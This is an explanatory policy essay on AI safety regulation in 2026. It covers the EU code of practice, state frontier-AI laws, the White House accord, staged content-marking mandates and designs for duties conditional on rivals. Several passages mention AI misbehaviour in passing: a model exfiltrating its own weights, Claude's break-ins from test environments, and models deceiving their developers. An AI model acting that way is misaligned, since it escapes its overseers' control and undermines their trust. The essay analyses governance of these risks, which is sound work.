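Besides disclosure, the EU requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way of doing so. The code is voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains, but a company that doesn't sign it must still comply with the law another way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

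### Whether a company can use its rivals as an excuse

Several companies' own frameworks allow weaker safeguards when a rival is careless. California's law rules out one version of that argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer whose model explains how to make a nerve agent can therefore argue that a textbook explains it just as well, but not that DeepSeek does. New York and Illinois use the same wording.

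This keeps two companies with unguarded models from each relying on the true claim that its own model adds almost nothing to the danger. But it affects only which risks a company must assess and report. The states leave the content of the framework to the company, so a framework that lets the company relax its safeguards when rivals are careless can still be lawful if the company publishes that clause and follows it.

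The EU code lets a provider consider rivals' models when deciding on security, but mostly not when deciding on release. A signatory may proceed only if the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, even if a competitor is acting recklessly. Other companies' models can still affect that judgment indirectly, because the evidence a signatory may gather includes analysis of what is already on the market.

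The code exempts a model from its security duty if anyone can download a more capable one. This weakest-link reasoning makes sense for theft by outsiders. Open-weight models are about three months behind in general ability, so the duty to guard a particular model could lapse within months of its release. The exemption is too broad, however, because the security duty also covers insider threats, which the code defines to include a model that copies its own weights out of the company. A better free model does nothing to prevent that. The rule that overall risk must be acceptable still applies, but an exemption only for outside theft would fit the reasoning better.

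Signatories can also do less outside testing of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. There must be no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable, and the company must know a great deal about it, so a company could not use a reckless rival's model. Companies will mostly compare new models with their own older ones.

Competitors can also make a developer's EU duties stricter. The code requires "state-of-the-art" methods in many places and defines the term as the forefront of the field, beyond best practice. If one developer invents a much better safeguard, the others may have to catch up. This resembles Anthropic's promise to match a rival's better measure, except that the EU can enforce its duties.

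OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to satisfy both California law and the EU code. In the section on safety measures, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, and it omits the exception for careless rivals that appears in its Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also compares how much a model helps a novice make a known biological weapon with how much the tools available in 2021 would help, so an open-weight model released in 2026 doesn't weaken the standard. This is the document that California law requires OpenAI to follow. If the company weakened a safeguard because of a rival, it might have to amend the document and publish its reasons, or risk a fine. The law may therefore have led OpenAI to make a firmer promise than the one in its own policy.

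### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, with commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the deadlines the signers agreed to in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it "will aim" to have a committee of independent directors review its compliance.

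Most of this work benefits the company that does it, and it responds directly to the break-ins of 2026. Six companies are enough to make it worthwhile, but would not be enough for a measure against misuse. Amazon, whose Ergo was the best American open-weight model in early December, has not signed, and neither has any Chinese company.

Secrecy is a bigger weakness. In August the government and the leading developers agreed on voluntary federal reviews of new models, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the public could not see the terms and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it. If the terms are secret, companies can't rely on what their rivals have accepted, and those left out of the talks can't copy it.

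### Marking AI-generated content

Laws on marking AI-generated content come closest to the phased mandates for aircraft and trains. A generator that marks its images is the sender, and a website that reads the mark and tells its users is the receiver. Article 50 of the EU AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act both impose duties in stages. California's act was due to take effect in January 2026, but in October 2025 the state delayed it to match the EU's date and added duties for websites and camera makers.

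| From | Law | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Companies that offer generators | Mark synthetic sound, images, video and text so that software can detect it |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | People and companies that use AI professionally to make deepfakes | Disclose that the content is artificial |
| 2 August 2026 | California | Generators with more than a million monthly users | Put a hidden mark in images, video and sound, and offer a free detection tool |
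| 1 January 2027 | California | Large online platforms | Read the marks, show users what they say, and leave them in place |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Websites that host generators for download or use | Not knowingly offer a generator that doesn't mark its output |
| 1 January 2028 | California | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Let users mark genuine recordings, with marking switched on by default |

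The order is sensible because platforms need marks to read. During the five months before platforms must act, the detection tool lets people read the first generators' marks, much as the FAA's ground stations received signals from the first aircraft with ADS-B. But each company has to provide a tool only for its own output, so a person checking one photograph may have to upload it to ten companies' tools.

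In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to comply. A grace period does more harm here than it did for trains, because the most familiar generators can meanwhile keep producing images that a detector cannot distinguish from anyone else's.

Tests from before the duties began show how much labeling is lost when only some parties take part. In *Missing the Mark*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that 38 percent adequately marked their output in machine-readable form. In the same year, the publication Indicator posted 516 pieces of AI-generated content on major platforms and found that the platforms had labeled about 30 percent correctly. If those rates held for every image, only about 11 percent of AI images would reach viewers with a label (0.38 × 0.30). The true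 share was probably higher, since the most popular generators were among those that marked their output. The calculation still explains why California put duties on both generator providers and platforms, since raising either rate to 100 percent alone would leave most images unlabeled.

Cameras can mark photographs as genuine, which addresses a different problem from marking AI-generated images. In the earlier example, with 45 of 50 AI-generated images marked, an unmarked image had a 9 percent chance of being AI-generated. If cameras also mark 25 of the 50 photographs, viewers have evidence that those 25 are genuine, but the chance for an unmarked image rises to 17 percent (5 of 30). People will therefore trust pictures from older phones less. This will last only a few years, because people replace phones much faster than cars.

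Forgers will still look for generators that leave no marks. California's rule for hosting websites is meant to make those generators harder to get, and it is the closest equivalent in current law to the gateway duty on phone companies. It can't stop people from using copies they have already downloaded, or stop a foreign website that ignores California law from offering such generators.

### The objection that only the obedient slow down

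Critics of stricter duties argue that a national rule slows only the developers who obey it. If American companies must stop their models from helping with cyberattacks, they say, criminals will use a Chinese open-weight model. If American companies must pause, their rivals will overtake them and the public will get the same dangerous models from less careful developers.

The objection that a mandate does little good unless others adopt it has almost no force against a rule that companies must check whether their tests can reach the internet, but it is nearly decisive against requiring a pause by companies with no lead over their competitors. Its force against misuse safeguards falls between these. Four replies to the objection are worth considering.

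### Starting with duties that work alone

A legislature can begin by requiring testing, monitoring, incident reports and audits, and wait to require the other measures until more countries join. The three states have done roughly this. This approach answers the objection for the measures required first, but it does almost nothing about misuse.

The existing reporting requirements are also weaker than they look, because all three state laws cover only "critical safety incidents". These include loss of control or theft of a model that causes death or injury, a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and deception of the developer that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Claude's four break-ins during testing injured nobody and showed no sign of concealment, so they probably meet none of these definitions, even though other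 developers could have learned a great deal from them.

When a company does report, its report is confidential. California's emergency office has to publish an anonymized summary each year from January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the first such summary in 2028, and Illinois requires one by 2029. A developer could therefore repeat a rival's mistake many months after the government had learned of it. The EU code is better because it calls for signatories to reconsider their frameworks after relevant incidents or near misses involving similar models. A state could improve its law with little effort by lowering the reporting threshold to include near misses and publishing redacted reports within weeks.

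### Duties that wait for other developers

A law could delay a stricter duty until enough other developers are under the same one, so that nobody has to go first. Some treaties similarly take effect only after enough countries have joined. The law would need to define "enough", which for a weakest-link measure means every developer with a comparable model.

In a hypothetical example, five developers can build a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks. Four are in countries willing to require misuse safeguards. The fifth is elsewhere and has no safeguards. It releases its model six months after the others and sells access to it from its own computers. Without safeguards, attacks start at ten a month and fall by a tenth each month, as in the earlier example, totaling 92 over two years. Each attack does $10 million of damage, and safeguards cost each developer $3 million a month.

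The four countries consider three designs. A *fixed* duty starts at once and lasts for two years. A *waiting* duty starts only when the fifth developer accepts it too. A *pausing* duty starts at once, stops when regulators confirm that an equally capable unguarded model is on sale, and resumes if the fifth developer accepts it.

| Design | Attacks prevented if the fifth never joins | Cost to the four | Attacks prevented if the fifth joins after a year | Cost to the four |
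|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 47 | $288 million | 67 | $288 million |
| Waiting | 0 | $0 | 20 | $144 million |
| Pausing | 47 | $72 million | 67 | $216 million |

The waiting design does worst because a misuse safeguard gives most of its benefit early, before the fifth developer catches up, and waiting loses those months. The design is better suited to a measure that gives no benefit until others join. If the fifth developer published its weights instead of selling access, joining after a year would be too late to help, and the waiting design would prevent no attacks.

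The table assumes that every criminal switches to the fifth developer's model as soon as it appears, so the pausing duty prevents as many attacks as the fixed duty for less money. In practice, some criminals won't bother to switch or won't know how. If the fifth developer never joins, the fixed duty costs $216 million more than the pausing duty, and 45 attacks take place after the sixth month. The extra cost is worth paying if safeguards on the four popular models would still stop at least about 48 percent of those attacks, or 16 percent if safeguards cost $1 million a month instead of $3 million. The duty should therefore pause only for expensive safeguards and stay permanent for cheap ones.

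The design of the duty also affects whether the four companies want the fifth developer to join. Under the pausing duty, they pay $72 million if it stays out and $216 million if it joins, so they have a reason to hope it stays out. Under the waiting duty, they pay nothing until it joins. Under the fixed duty, they pay the same either way and would rather compete against a rival with the same costs. Companies in that position often become the most vocal supporters of an international rule. A government that chooses the pausing design might not get the four companies' support for one.

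The example depends heavily on the six-month gap between the fifth developer and the others. Without that gap, the fixed duty would prevent nothing in the first year and could waste the whole $288 million, and the waiting and pausing designs would give identical results.

### Controlling access to markets, computers and chips

If the fifth developer will not accept the duty, the four countries can try to make refusing less attractive. New York and Illinois already have a mild version of this. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. New York's law applies to any model "developed, deployed, or operating" there, so it covers foreign companies too. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market.

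Losing a market matters more to a company that sells subscriptions than to one that gives its model weights away, earns little there and may fall below the $500 million revenue threshold. Closing the market to the second kind of company would mainly stop law-abiding businesses from using its model, since criminals could still download it from another country.

Cloud companies are a better target, because the largest open-weight models need at least eight high-end chips. A government could require these companies to know who their customers are and to refuse to host certain models without safeguards. This resembles the FCC's rules for phone companies that bring in foreign calls, and it has similar gaps. A cloud company that rents out a bare machine may not be able to tell which model the customer runs on it, and the customer can rent abroad. The rule would also become less effective as smaller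 models improved and criminals could run them on their own computers.

Limits on chip exports work earlier, by slowing the training of the unguarded model. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In the invented example, if chip limits stretched the fifth developer's lag from six months to nine, safeguards would prevent 61 attacks instead of 47. Preventing the 14 extra attacks would avoid about $144 million of damage, and the other four developers would pay $36 million for three more months of safeguards. But the restrictions encourage China to make its own chips, and if it succeeds, it will no longer respond to the threat of restrictions. They also make an agreement harder to negotiate, because Chinese officials can reasonably suspect that American safety policy is meant to keep them behind.

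### Certifying whole countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose that an international organization certify countries instead of companies. It would set minimum standards and check whether each government enforces them on developers in its territory. Members would pass laws banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries the specialized chips that AI needs.

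Aviation provides a test of the idea, because the FAA rates each country's aviation regulator instead of inspecting every foreign airline. Airlines from a country with a failing grade can keep their existing routes to the United States but can't add flights. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, which put pressure on the Mexican government, the only party able to fix the problem. Mexico changed its law and its inspections, and regained the top grade in September 2023.

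Certification would help with two difficulties that the other replies leave open. A company like Anthropic, which promises to do more when its competitors can show that they are careful, could rely on one judgment about each country instead of assessing every rival. A duty to wait or pause would also have a clear trigger, based on whether every country with a developer at that level holds a certificate.

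The penalty is the plan's weak point because a country with a large home market and its own chip industry loses much less by staying uncertified than Mexico did, whose airlines depended on American passengers. The plan needs both the United States and China, and each would have to let outsiders judge its regulators. It also covers only civilian AI, so a military laboratory could build the same model without breaking any rule. And certification would not stop a leak from a certified country, just as the ozone treaty did not stop secret CFC production in China.

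A smaller group of countries could start with the parts that don't depend on universal membership. For example, companies would save money if even two countries recognized each other's audits. Illinois law does something similar domestically. It lets a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if one is created.

### Attempts at a wider agreement in 2026

Three proposals in November 2026 tried to get more countries and companies to adopt AI safety measures. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States,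 China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The alerts are useful even in a group of this size, but limits on misuse would not be, because two of the largest American developers and every Chinese one could be outside it. The group's membership also only partly overlaps with that of the White House accord. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents, Google and Meta signed only the White House accord, and Microsoft signed only the French document.

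Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year. The UN has the membership that the Paris Call lacks. But a treaty can take years to come into force after countries adopt it, and the ballast water convention took more than 13.

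A week later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that the UK would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". His office described the compact's aims as human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a promising forum because it is small and includes both the United States and China, though neither has committed to the compact.

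Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That applies the waiting design to a whole statute. Waiting is reasonable for a pause, or for safeguards too expensive for British companies to bear alone, but it is a poor approach to incident reports and independent testing, which would protect people in Britain as soon as one company there complied.
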